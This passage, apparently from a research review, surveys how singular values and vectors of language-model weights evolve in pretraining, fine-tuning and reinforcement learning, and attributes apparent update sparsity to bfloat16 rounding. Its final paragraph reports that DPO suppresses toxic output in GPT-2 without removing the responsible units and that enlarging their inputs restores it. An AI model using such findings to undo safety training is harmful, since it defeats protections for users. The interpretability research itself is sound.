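Han and colleagues showed that weight decay during pretraining changes the rank of attention matrices, but they compared finished models. To follow how the matrices change during training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points in its training. EleutherAI released checkpoints for its Pythia models, the Allen Institute for AI released them for its OLMo models, and some research groups pretrain smaller models of their own. A single matrix in these models can have tens of millions of entries, so most studies track its singular values and singular vectors.

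### A spectrum that settles before the weights do

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, pretrained two GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights and two LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion. Throughout training, they calculated the cosine similarity between each weight matrix and its final version, and between the matrix's list of singular values and the final list. The singular values reached a similarity close to 1 much earlier than the matrices, which approached their final state gradually.

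To measure how fast the shape of a spectrum changes, the researchers divided all the singular values by their sum and took the length of the difference between one step and the next:

variation = ‖σ(t+1)/Σσ(t+1) − σ(t)/Σσ(t)‖

Dividing the singular values by their sum removes the matrix's overall size, so values of 3 and 1 give the same list as 6 and 2, (0.75, 0.25). In the smaller GPT-2 model, the variation peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss on held-out text dropped from about 10 to 4. The variation then fell to about 0.0001, after which the loss declined only slowly. The other three models showed the same pattern. Feed-forward matrices varied less than attention matrices, but both settled as the loss levelled off.

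The late variation is small but not negligible. For a random 768-by-768 matrix, the size of the square matrices in this model, the normalized list of singular values has a Euclidean length of about 0.04. Changes of 0.0001 per step, all in the same direction, would therefore transform the spectrum within a few hundred steps. Its shape stayed nearly the same for thousands of steps, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

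### What a random walk would do

Part of this pattern requires no learning. If a matrix starts at zero and each step adds an independent random matrix, its singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law throughout, so the spectrum grows but keeps the same shape. The entries still keep changing, and a quarter of the way through the run, the matrix has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its final version.

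Spectra are so stable because a matrix has far more ways to rotate than to stretch. For a small change dW, each singular value changes by

dσᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀ dW vᵢ

where uᵢ and vᵢ are its singular vectors. In a 768-by-768 matrix, dW has 589,824 independent parts, and only these 768 affect the singular values to first order. The rest rotate the vectors. A small change in a random direction is therefore about 99.9 percent rotation.

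So the early settling is weak evidence that the model has finished some kind of learning. But a random walk can't explain the burst of change before step 1,000, or why trained spectra lose their random shape.

### Do growing weights explain it?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the settling to the growth of the weights. If a matrix grows while the training steps stay about the same size, each step changes a smaller share of it. They proved that in a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, trained by plain gradient descent from small weights, the variation eventually stays below a bound proportional to η/‖W‖, the learning rate divided by the norm of the matrix. Under further assumptions about how clearly the model separates tokens and classes, the variation also limits how much the loss falls per step.

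The proof assumes that the norm of every matrix grows at every step. This is plausible without weight decay, but developers normally use it. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion weights on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens and compared them with the public version, which was trained on 4 trillion. The Frobenius and spectral norms were highest at around 100 billion tokens and lower in the models trained for longer. The models come from separate runs, so they don't show how a single matrix changes over time, but they cast doubt on the assumption for long training.

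The variation in the GPT-2 example fell about a hundredfold. If the learning rate and the gradients had stayed the same size, the norm would have had to grow about a hundredfold to explain the whole drop. Other causes, such as smaller gradients or steps that increasingly cancel, probably also contributed.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the training settings and recorded the variation and the loss:

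| Change | Model | Variation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | GPT-2, 124 million | drops sharply | starts falling again |
| Learning rate lowered gradually | GPT-2, 124 million | falls steadily | keeps improving |
| Weight decay added | LLaMA, 0.5 billion | higher | similar for 60,000 steps, then lower |
| Muon instead of Adam | GPT-2, 124 million | about ten times lower after settling | lower |

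Muon is a recent optimizer for weight matrices. It keeps a running average of the gradients, as momentum does, and then sets all the singular values of that average to about 1 while keeping its singular vectors. An average with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 would become an update with all three near 1. Directions that received weak gradients therefore change about as much as those that received strong ones.

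The results for the learning rate and weight decay agree with the bound, but this is almost a matter of arithmetic, since smaller steps change everything less and the same step changes a matrix with smaller weights more. They give little support to the idea that a stable spectrum keeps the loss from falling. The loss improved both when Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate, which made the spectrum more stable, and when they added weight decay, which made it less stable. They explain the first result by a tighter limit on the spectrum and the second by a looser one, and they concede that low variation is not a sign of good performance. They did not directly fix or change the shape of the spectrum in these experiments. The evidence linking its settling to the slowdown of learning is that the two happen at the same time, along with a theorem about a much simpler model.

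### Falling rank and new outliers

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, looked for common patterns in networks for images, speech and language. An extended account is in Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis. The language model was a 12-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. In all the networks, the largest singular values outgrew the rest and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell. (Effective rank here is the logarithm of the entropy form defined earlier, divided by the ordinary rank. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.20 instead of 2.21.)

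Strong directions also grew fastest in the two-layer linear network. But the exact solution requires the first layer's output directions to match the second layer's input directions. Yunis found only weak matches between neighbouring layers, which appeared soon after training began and then became more diffuse. The linear theory therefore predicts the right pattern for these networks but doesn't explain how it arises.

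Weight decay lowered the transformer's effective rank further. Across settings of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, the rank fell more with each increase, and at 10 the weights collapsed. This is causal evidence that weight decay lowers the rank, but it doesn't show how the lower rank affects the model. Moderate weight decay sometimes improved performance, but it also changes the size of the weights, so the improvement may not come from the lower rank.

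Yunis examined a feed-forward layer across the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. The layer's singular values again grew unequally, but they also contracted later in training. This fits the lower norms that Borodin and colleagues found in OLMo models after long training.

Borodin and colleagues found that after 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had begun to develop a power-law tail, as some theories of well-trained networks predict. From 100 billion tokens on, these spectra also had outliers and several narrow peaks, which a power law doesn't describe. The spectra of the feed-forward matrices kept a tail close to a power law, but the fit got worse with more training even as the models improved. A good power-law fit is therefore an unreliable sign that a language model is well trained.

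These changes can be consistent with a spectrum that settles by step 1,000, because a few outliers barely affect cosine similarity. If a matrix has 100 singular values of 1 and five of them rise to 2, the similarity between the old and new lists is still 0.98, while the stable rank falls from 100 to 29. Zhang and colleagues also compared each spectrum with the one at the end of its own run, so a spectrum that matched early could still change if training continued for much longer.

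The complex spectra appeared in the same models that later adapted best to mathematics. Before any further training, the OLMo models solved few mathematical problems, regardless of how long they had been pretrained. After the same further training on mathematical text, those pretrained longer did better. Borodin and colleagues suggest that the complex spectra are a prerequisite for this adaptation, but they did not test that directly, and longer pretraining changes much else in a model.

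### Weak directions that matter

If training concentrates a matrix in a few strong directions, removing the weak ones might have little effect. Yunis removed the weaker half of the singular values from every matrix except those in the final layer, and the networks performed almost as well as before. Removing the stronger half instead did not preserve their performance.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found an exception by removing smaller groups. They sorted the singular values of each matrix in a Pythia model with 410 million weights into ten groups by size, then set one group to zero in all matrices of one type. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. (A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.)

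| Matrix type | Spectrum after training | Effect of removing singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | large outliers | largest group matters most, and the effect shrinks towards the smaller ones |
| Attention output | close to random | only a few of the values matter much |
| Feed-forward, both matrices | outliers at both ends | largest group matters most, but the smallest matters more than the middle groups |

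The feed-forward matrices differ from the others in shape, which makes it easier to detect when training has shrunk a singular value. A random 4,096-by-1,024 matrix has no singular values near zero, because its Marchenko-Pastur band runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times a typical value. If training lowers one singular value to 0.2 times the typical value, the layer has learned to respond weakly to the corresponding direction, which is as specific a change as learning to respond strongly. A square random matrix already has many singular values close to zero, so another small one is hard to distinguish.

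A direction with a small singular value can also contribute a lot to the output if the activity along it is large. For example, a direction with a singular value of 0.2 and activity 20 times the usual size contributes four times as much as a direction with a singular value of 1 and activity of the usual size.

The results of Yunis et al. and Staats et al. are compatible if weak directions become important only late in training. The Pythia model was trained on far more text than the Wikipedia model, and its smallest singular values became related to the data only in the later stages of pretraining. The two experiments also removed different groups of directions from different models, so they don't show how important weak directions are in general.

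Directions that look random can also be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. They then removed singular values that made up 80 percent of the total in those two layers. The normal network's accuracy fell only from 53.5 to about 50 percent, while the frozen network's fell from 46 percent to chance. Training had concentrated the useful signal in a few directions in the normal network, whereas the later layers of the frozen network had learned to use a signal spread over all of them. So a spectrum close to the random law can be evidence that a matrix learned little, but the network may still need that matrix.

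### Single weights with large effects

A spectrum can also fail to show how important an individual weight is. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that some models with billions of weights stop producing sensible text when one particular weight is set to zero. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did much less damage.

These super weights are in the second matrix of an early feed-forward layer. Each one multiplies a large activation and writes the result into one coordinate of the residual stream. Because later layers only add to the stream, this very large value persists through most of the model. Without the super weight, the model assigns too much probability to common words such as "the". Restoring the large activation by hand after removing the weight recovered only part of the lost performance, so the weight must have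 other effects too.

The effect of a weight depends on its size, the activation it multiplies and what later layers do with the result. The removal experiments are causal evidence that a finished model needs its super weight, but they do not show that the model had to develop one to learn language. Another training run might spread the same function over many weights.

### Rotating a matrix without stretching it

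Singular values and singular vectors change together in ordinary training, so tracking them can't show which of the two changes is necessary. Suppose a layer with two inputs responds to the first with strength 3 and to the second with strength 1. If training rotates its input directions by 90 degrees, its singular values are still 3 and 1, but it now responds most strongly to the second input.

Borodin and colleagues separated the effects of changes in singular vectors and singular values in models that had already been pretrained. They continued training on specialized text such as mathematics, then restored the old singular values. If a matrix was UΣVᵀ before this stage and U′Σ′V′ᵀ after it, the hybrid was U′ΣV′ᵀ. The hybrid models performed as well as those that kept the new singular values, so the gains from this stage depended on the changes in singular vectors. The singular vectors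 that changed most belonged to the peaks in the spectrum.

Much of the change in direction was also unnecessary. After long pretraining, some attention heads changed strongly whatever the new text was, while others did so only for a particular kind of text. The researchers ranked the heads by how much more they changed during training on mathematics than during training on ordinary text. Using this ranking, they could restore up to 60 percent of the heads to their earlier weights without noticeably hurting performance. In the 7-billion-weight model, restoring about 15 percent of the heads raised accuracy on mathematical problems by up to 4 percent. In a model pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, the changes were spread more evenly over the heads, and performance fell quickly as they restored heads.

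The changes were not confined to a few directions either. Borodin and colleagues decomposed the weight change itself and removed its smallest singular values:

| Model | Removed from the weight change | Accuracy on mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 30% | about a tenth lower |
| 7 billion weights | 50% | no measurable drop |
| 13 billion weights | 70% | no measurable drop |

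Even the largest of these models needed nearly a third of the directions, many more than the handful recurrent networks needed on laboratory tasks.

These experiments concern a late stage, when the spectrum already has its trained shape. Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea from the first step in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*. Their method, POET, writes each matrix as

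W = R W₀ P

where W₀ is a fixed random matrix and R and P are orthogonal, which means that they can rotate or reflect a vector but can't change its length. Training adjusts only R and P, so W keeps the singular values of W₀ throughout. In their experiments with LLaMA models of up to 1.3 billion weights, POET reached a lower perplexity than AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay that most developers use. Pion, a later method, also trains by rotation and keeps the singular values nearly constant.

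POET's success therefore shows that a language model can learn well without the effective rank of these matrices falling or some singular values outgrowing the rest, although both are common in ordinary training. The singular vectors must change, because they are all that POET can alter in these matrices. The starting spectrum still matters, because POET cannot correct unsuitable singular values.

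The singular values of a product of matrices can change even when those of each matrix stay fixed. An attention head's scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices. If each matrix has singular values 3 and 1, their product has singular values 9 and 1 when the directions with the larger values align, but 3 and 3 when the larger-value direction of each matrix aligns with the smaller-value direction of the other. Rotating these directions can therefore make the product's spectrum more or less concentrated, so the low rank that Han and colleagues found in such products could in principle arise without any change in the spectra of the separate matrices.

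Shared directions may also explain why some models can be averaged successfully. Yunis found that pairs of networks shared their strongest singular vectors when averaging their weights worked well, but not otherwise. Borodin and colleagues averaged OLMo models trained from the same checkpoint on different kinds of text. The averaged models worked better the longer the original pretraining had been, although training one model on both kinds of text was better still. Long pretraining may make the strongest directions stable enough for both models to keep them during later training.

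### From weights to representations

Activity in a language model does not simply become more concentrated as the effective rank of its weights falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of activity in Pythia and OLMo checkpoints. They describe three phases:

| Phase | Activity | What the model learns |
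|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | collapses into few directions | first rough predictions |
| Expansion | spreads over more directions | short word sequences from the training text |
| Compression | becomes concentrated again | tasks that depend on longer context |

The rank of the activity can rise while the rank of the weights falls, because activity also depends on the inputs. The expansion and compression phases coincide with changes in what the models can do, but this timing does not show that expansion causes memorization or that compression causes better use of context.

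*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual features using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activity of many checkpoints at once. The crosscoder learns one set of features for all the checkpoints but gives each feature a separate vector at each one. If a feature's vector is close to zero at early checkpoints and larger at later ones, the feature emerged in between. Many features began to form at around the same point in training, and more complex ones tended to appear later. This method shows when the representation changes but doesn't identify the weights responsible.

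Staats and colleagues directly compared a layer's weights with its input activity. They calculated the directions along which the inputs vary independently, and for each singular vector of the layer's weight matrix they recorded the best match among those directions. A random vector in 768 dimensions has a best match of about 0.12. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the best matches exceeded 0.5 for the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values, and were much lower for those with singular values inside the random band.

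Pythia's checkpoints show when this relation develops. In the tenth block, the matrices' directions did not match the activity before training. After 1,000 steps, the strongest directions of every type of matrix had begun to match it. The match then grew for the query, key and value matrices and disappeared for the attention output matrix. In the feed-forward matrices, the weakest directions began to match the activity only late in pretraining.

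In the removal experiments, the groups of singular values that matched the activity were mostly also those whose removal did the most damage, so the match is more than a resemblance. But the experiments don't show whether the pattern appeared first in the weights or in the activity. A layer's weights adapt to the activity they receive, and that activity depends on the weights of the layers below, which are changing at the same time.

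## Language models after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a language model further so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests or solves harder problems. This changes the weights far less than pretraining does. After reinforcement learning, most weights often seem to have the same stored value as before. Experiments have traced much of this effect to the way computers round numbers. Before those experiments, researchers took it to mean that reinforcement learning trains only a small part of the network.

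### Learning from given answers and from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in those answers. The answers usually come from people or from another model, so they may contain wording that the model would rarely produce.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score, or reward, for each. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often check the answer, and researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. GRPO, a widely used method, samples several answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one of four answers is right and gets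 a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer's value is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four are right, each has a value of 0 and the problem has no effect on the weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) lies between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, which other models may have written. The studies below mostly count it as reinforcement learning.

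### Most stored weights stay the same

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

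The updates were sparse but had nearly full rank. In four models, the average rank of the weight change was more than 99 percent of the maximum.

To test whether training only the changed weights was enough, the researchers repeated the training from the original model with all other weights frozen. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the partly frozen model solved 72.2 percent of a set of mathematical problems, compared with 69.8 percent for the fully trained model. With DPO, its average accuracy on five tests was 41.9 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for the fully trained model. As with lottery tickets, the researchers had to train the full model first to find the right weights.

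Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the two versions were nearly identical, with 94.0 percent of the weights matching for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME. These figures include the frozen weights, which match automatically. In the PRIME run, about 80 percent of the weights were frozen, so only about half of the weights that were free to change ended at the same value.

The kind of data seemed to matter more than the kind of training:

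| Training | Answers similar to the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| DPO, after supervised training on similar data | yes | 81.4% |
| Supervised, on other answers | no | 6.8% |
| DPO, without supervised training on similar data | no | 7.7% |

By contrast, removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point changed the result only from 69.8 to 68.8 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little change to learn from answers it was already likely to produce. However, several of these figures come from public models that were trained differently, so other settings, such as the learning rate, may also have contributed.

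### How small steps disappear

Most language models compute with bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the power of two, and seven give the digits, so there are 128 evenly spaced values between any power of two and the next. Between 1/64 and 1/32, these values are about 0.00012 apart. Between 1 and 2, they are 64 times further apart, so larger weights need larger changes to reach the next value.

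Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, use the rule that a change registers only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008. A typical step of Adam is about as large as the learning rate, which they set to 0.000003, so the weight would need roughly 26 steps in one direction. (The exact distance from a stored value of this size to the point where rounding changes is 0.00006, or 20 steps.)

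Training programs usually keep a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small updates can add up, and round it to bfloat16 for the model's computations. A weight in this copy can therefore change over many steps before the model's behavior changes.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematical problems. At each step, about 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed the same, so zero gradients can't explain why so few weights changed. In these models, 95 to 98 percent of the weights were too large for a single typical step to change their rounded values. The share of unchanged weights dipped as the learning rate rose over the first 20 steps, then soon recovered. Higher learning rates changed more weights, but rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

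These figures describe single steps. If each step changed a random 1 percent of the weights, only about 2 percent would be unchanged after 400 steps. Far more are unchanged after full training runs, so either the steps must keep changing the same weights, or later steps must reverse earlier changes.

How far a weight moves also depends on whether the steps share a direction. Over 400 steps of 0.000003 in one direction, a weight of 0.02 moves by 0.0012, or about ten stored values. If the direction is random at each step, the weight typically moves only 20 steps' worth, or 0.00006, which is about half the gap between stored values. Training on answers unlike the model's own might push weights more consistently in one direction. That could explain why such data produced dense updates in the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, but this conjecture would need its own test.

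### A better test of sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that rule, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 is unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead used a threshold of 0.1 percent of the weight's size, which for bfloat16 numbers is the same as requiring identical stored values. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning.

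Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the older threshold to two of the same models:

| Model after reinforcement learning | Unchanged, fixed threshold | Unchanged, relative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The choice of threshold probably explains only part of the difference. Two different bfloat16 values can be less than 0.00001 apart only if both have magnitudes below about 0.002. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a similar model, Miahi and Belilovsky found that 5 percent of the weights had magnitudes below 0.0016. The two groups may also have converted the files differently or counted different matrices.

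Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Both they and Miahi and Belilovsky cite experiments by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity disappeared when the whole model used 32-bit numbers. Rounding is therefore necessary for the sparsity. But it does not explain why supervised fine-tuning, which usually produces models in the same lower-precision format, changes so many more weights than reinforcement learning. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute this to the smaller learning rates of reinforcement learning, and Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it to the data. Comparing both kinds of training at the same learning rate, for the same number of steps, would help separate these explanations.

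### Does the pretrained model decide where changes occur?

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the updates look sparse, but argue that the pretrained model determines which weights visibly change. They compared five models that other groups had trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. In the query matrix of one block, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one model of a pair changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

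They explain this pattern by three "gates" that each update passes through:

1. Reinforcement learning limits how much the model's output probabilities can change in one step, which also limits the size of the weight change.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights directs this small change away from the strongest singular directions.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes.

The mathematics behind the second gate limits how far singular vectors can rotate. If σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values, the angle θ between the old and new sets of the k strongest directions satisfies

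sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

with ‖ΔW‖ the spectral norm of the change. If the two values are 3 and 1 and the change has a norm of 0.1, the angle is less than 3 degrees. But this limit applies to any small change, including a random one or one from supervised fine-tuning. It explains why strong directions stay stable when updates are small, not why reinforcement learning would avoid them. The limit from the first gate also applies to one step at a time, and the effects of many steps can add up.

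Zhu and colleagues identified the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix, as a proxy for the directions in which the loss is most sensitive. Reinforcement learning changed the weights at these positions less often than chance would predict, and changed small weights more often. Rounding alone could produce a pattern like this, because a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes.

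Rounding could also make separate runs change many of the same weights. Suppose the smaller half of the weights each have a 60 percent chance of registering a change, and the larger half each have a 12 percent chance. Each run then changes 36 percent of the weights. If two runs are otherwise independent, 52 percent of the weights changed in one also change in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues measured an overlap of about 60 percent between two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

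Zhu and colleagues also altered the pretrained weights before training. In one layer of a 4-billion-weight model, they rotated the value and output matrices in matching ways, so that the model still computed the same function. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in that layer but stayed high in the untouched layers. This is causal evidence that the pretrained weights influence which entries change. But the rotation also changes which entries are large and which are small, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the second gate from that of rounding. In another layer, they also reordered the attention heads, which lowers the overlap by itself because it moves the same weights to new positions.

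A further experiment trained only selected weights. Training the small weights and those outside the marked set, about 70 percent of the total, closely followed the course of full training. Training only the half of the weights that ranked highest in the low-rank approximation worked worst. The choice of weights therefore matters for learning, although the large weights are again at a disadvantage because small steps change them less often.

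### Which layers change

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in almost all layers and types of matrix, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed. Wu and colleagues also found little difference between the blocks, but few changes in the token embeddings and output layer. After supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the output layer had changed substantially.

Rounding probably explains why so few weights change in the normalization layers. Their scales are often close to 1, and by the 1/256 rule such a weight would need about 1,300 steps of 0.000003 in one direction before its stored value changed. An even spread of changed weights across layers doesn't mean that all layers matter equally, or that the representation changes equally at every depth. Billa's fine-tuned models, for example, changed most near the output.

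Two training runs that change the same weights may not learn the same thing. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same starting point. In nearly every layer, the cosine similarity between the two models' weight changes was close to zero. Merging the two models, by averaging their weights or by other standard methods, produced models that were worse at school-level mathematics, while the same methods improved a pair of supervised models. However, the supervised pair started from low accuracy, so it had more room to improve. Two weight changes with a cosine near zero can also share a small component that strongly affects the network's activity, as in the wide matrices discussed earlier.

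### Adapters of rank one

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + cBA

Here c is a constant, A has r rows and B has r columns, so the change has a rank of at most r. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-one adapter for it has 8,192.

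John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that such rank-one adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict the full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured. But rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, and rounding can create many of them. Suppose training adds 0.001 to every entry of a small matrix, which is a change of rank one:

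| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training, first row | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weights before training, second row | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stored change, first row | about 0.001 | 0 |
| Stored change, second row | 0 | about 0.001 |

The two weights of 1 round back to their old value, so the stored change has rank two and half of its entries are zero. Rounding has turned a dense change of rank one into a sparse change of full rank. This shows that a simple underlying change can look sparse and full rank in the stored weights, but it does not prove that the true updates of language models have low rank. Truncating the update, as Schuessler and colleagues did with their recurrent networks, would be a better test of how many directions the behaviour depends on.

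Even if full training uses many directions, the task may not require them. Schulman and his colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most about one bit of information per answer. In their example, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits, while rank-one adapters throughout an 8-billion-weight model have about 3 million trainable numbers.

An adapter can change a matrix in ways that full training does not. Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA often introduces strong new singular vectors, which they call intruder dimensions, that resemble none of the pretrained ones. For example, adding an independent rank-one change of strength 3 to a random 512-by-512 matrix with singular values between 0 and 2 produces a new singular value of 3.33, so the strongest direction in the matrix is a new one. When the researchers weakened the intruder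 dimensions after training, the models predicted ordinary text better and lost little of their new skill. The intruder dimensions had therefore caused some of the models' forgetting of what they learned in pretraining.

PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its adapter from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix. Zhu and colleagues predicted that this would not help reinforcement learning. In their experiments with ranks of 8, 32 and 64, PiSSA did no better than LoRA and collapsed more often at high learning rates. They attribute these results to the choice of directions. But PiSSA also starts with larger adapter matrices A and B, so a step of the same size changes their product more, and it may have needed a lower learning rate.

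### Do singular vectors rotate together?

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, propose a general rule for the change in each matrix. They compared a 1.5-billion-weight model with two descendants, one that had learned to follow instructions and one that had learned from the long written reasoning of a larger model. If the original matrix is UΣVᵀ, they find that the new one is approximately

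W ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

All the main singular values grow or shrink by nearly the same factor α, and the same rotation Q applies to both the left and right singular vectors. The same pattern has been reported after reinforcement learning.

To test the rule, they replaced parts of the trained matrices and measured accuracy on school-level mathematics:

| Replacement | Instruction model | Reasoning model |
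|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Original singular values, rescaled | 85.6% | 69.5% |
| Singular values of a different pretrained model, rescaled | 0% | 0% |
| Original singular vectors on the output side only | 0% | 0% |
| Output side rebuilt with the rotation of the input side | 84.5% | 61.5% |

A shared rotation of the singular vectors can leave a matrix unchanged. If all singular values equal σ, the rule gives (UQ)(σI)(VQ)ᵀ = σUQQᵀVᵀ = σUVᵀ, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix I. This casts doubt on He and Cao's conclusion that the shared rotation contains most of what the model learned.

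When a matrix has nearly equal singular values, a tiny change to it can rotate its left and right singular vectors together by a large angle. For example, if the singular vectors of the two-by-two identity matrix are taken to be the coordinate axes, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries changes the matrix by 1 percent but turns both sets of vectors by 45 degrees. If the singular values were 3 and 1, the same addition would turn the vectors by only 0.3 degrees.

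This example also reproduces the last two rows of the table. Restoring the old vectors on one side turns the matrix into a rotation by about 45 degrees, which is completely different from the trained matrix. Applying the other side's rotation recovers the trained matrix. The collapse and recovery therefore show that the two sets of vectors must match. They would happen even if the rotation contained nothing useful.

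The gaps between singular values determine how much of the finding this explains. In a random 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with singular values between 0 and 2, neighbouring values are 0.002 apart on average. Almost any update to such a matrix will mix neighbouring singular vectors, and will do so similarly for the left and right ones. This probably accounts for much of the joint rotation in the middle of the spectrum, where most singular vectors lie.

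It can't account for a rotation between directions of very different strength. Such a rotation changes which inputs a layer responds to most strongly. He and Cao's control was a model with different pretraining, whose weights differ much more. Testing random updates of the same size as the real ones would show whether the joint rotation is specific to training.

The effect of uniform scaling is clearer in the query and key matrices. If both grow by 5 percent, the attention scores grow by about 10 percent, which makes attention more concentrated. A position with a score of 4 among 255 others with a score of 0 would then receive 24 percent of the attention instead of 18. In the reasoning models, the attention output matrices grew more than the others. He and Cao suggest that this growth encourages longer answers. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens in the tests above, so the reasoning model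 may have scored higher with the original singular values because it wrote shorter answers.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, also found that singular values hardly changed and that the singular vectors mattered more. They trained two models on a card game in which players combine four cards to make 24, then tested them with different values for the face cards. Llama's accuracy under the new rules peaked at 17.5 percent early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0 percent by the end, and rose to 15.4 percent after reinforcement learning. Restoring either the singular vectors for the largest 20 percent of singular values or the first quarter of the layers recovered 70 to 80 percent of the lost ability. These results fit those of Borodin and colleagues, who restored their models' original singular values and found that the models kept their new skills.

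Jin and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rotated the singular vectors almost equally, whereas Zhu and colleagues found much less rotation after reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Zhu and colleagues examined only the strongest directions. Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors and attributed the large angles to rotation of the weak ones, but their measure sorts the angles by size, so it does not show which singular values the large angles belong to. Their manuscript also contains unfinished notes, which makes it weaker evidence.

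### From small updates to behaviour

The number of changed weights does not predict how the model's activity changes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, whose study of pretraining phases is described in the previous section, found that activity spread over more directions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, activity was concentrated in fewer directions and the model's answers were less varied. DPO therefore resembles supervised fine-tuning in its effect on activity, even though its weight changes can be as sparse as those of reinforcement learning. These are correlations, and other differences between the methods could explain them.

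Small changes can also suppress a behaviour while leaving the weights that produce it in place. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT-2 less likely to write insults and obscenities. They found hidden units whose outgoing weights raise the scores of such words. DPO barely changed these weights, but many small changes elsewhere shifted the units' inputs so that the units were active less often. When the researchers enlarged the incoming weights of a few of these units, the toxic language returned. Similarly, in the earlier example, a 1.4 percent change in its weights stopped a ReLU unit from activating on any input.

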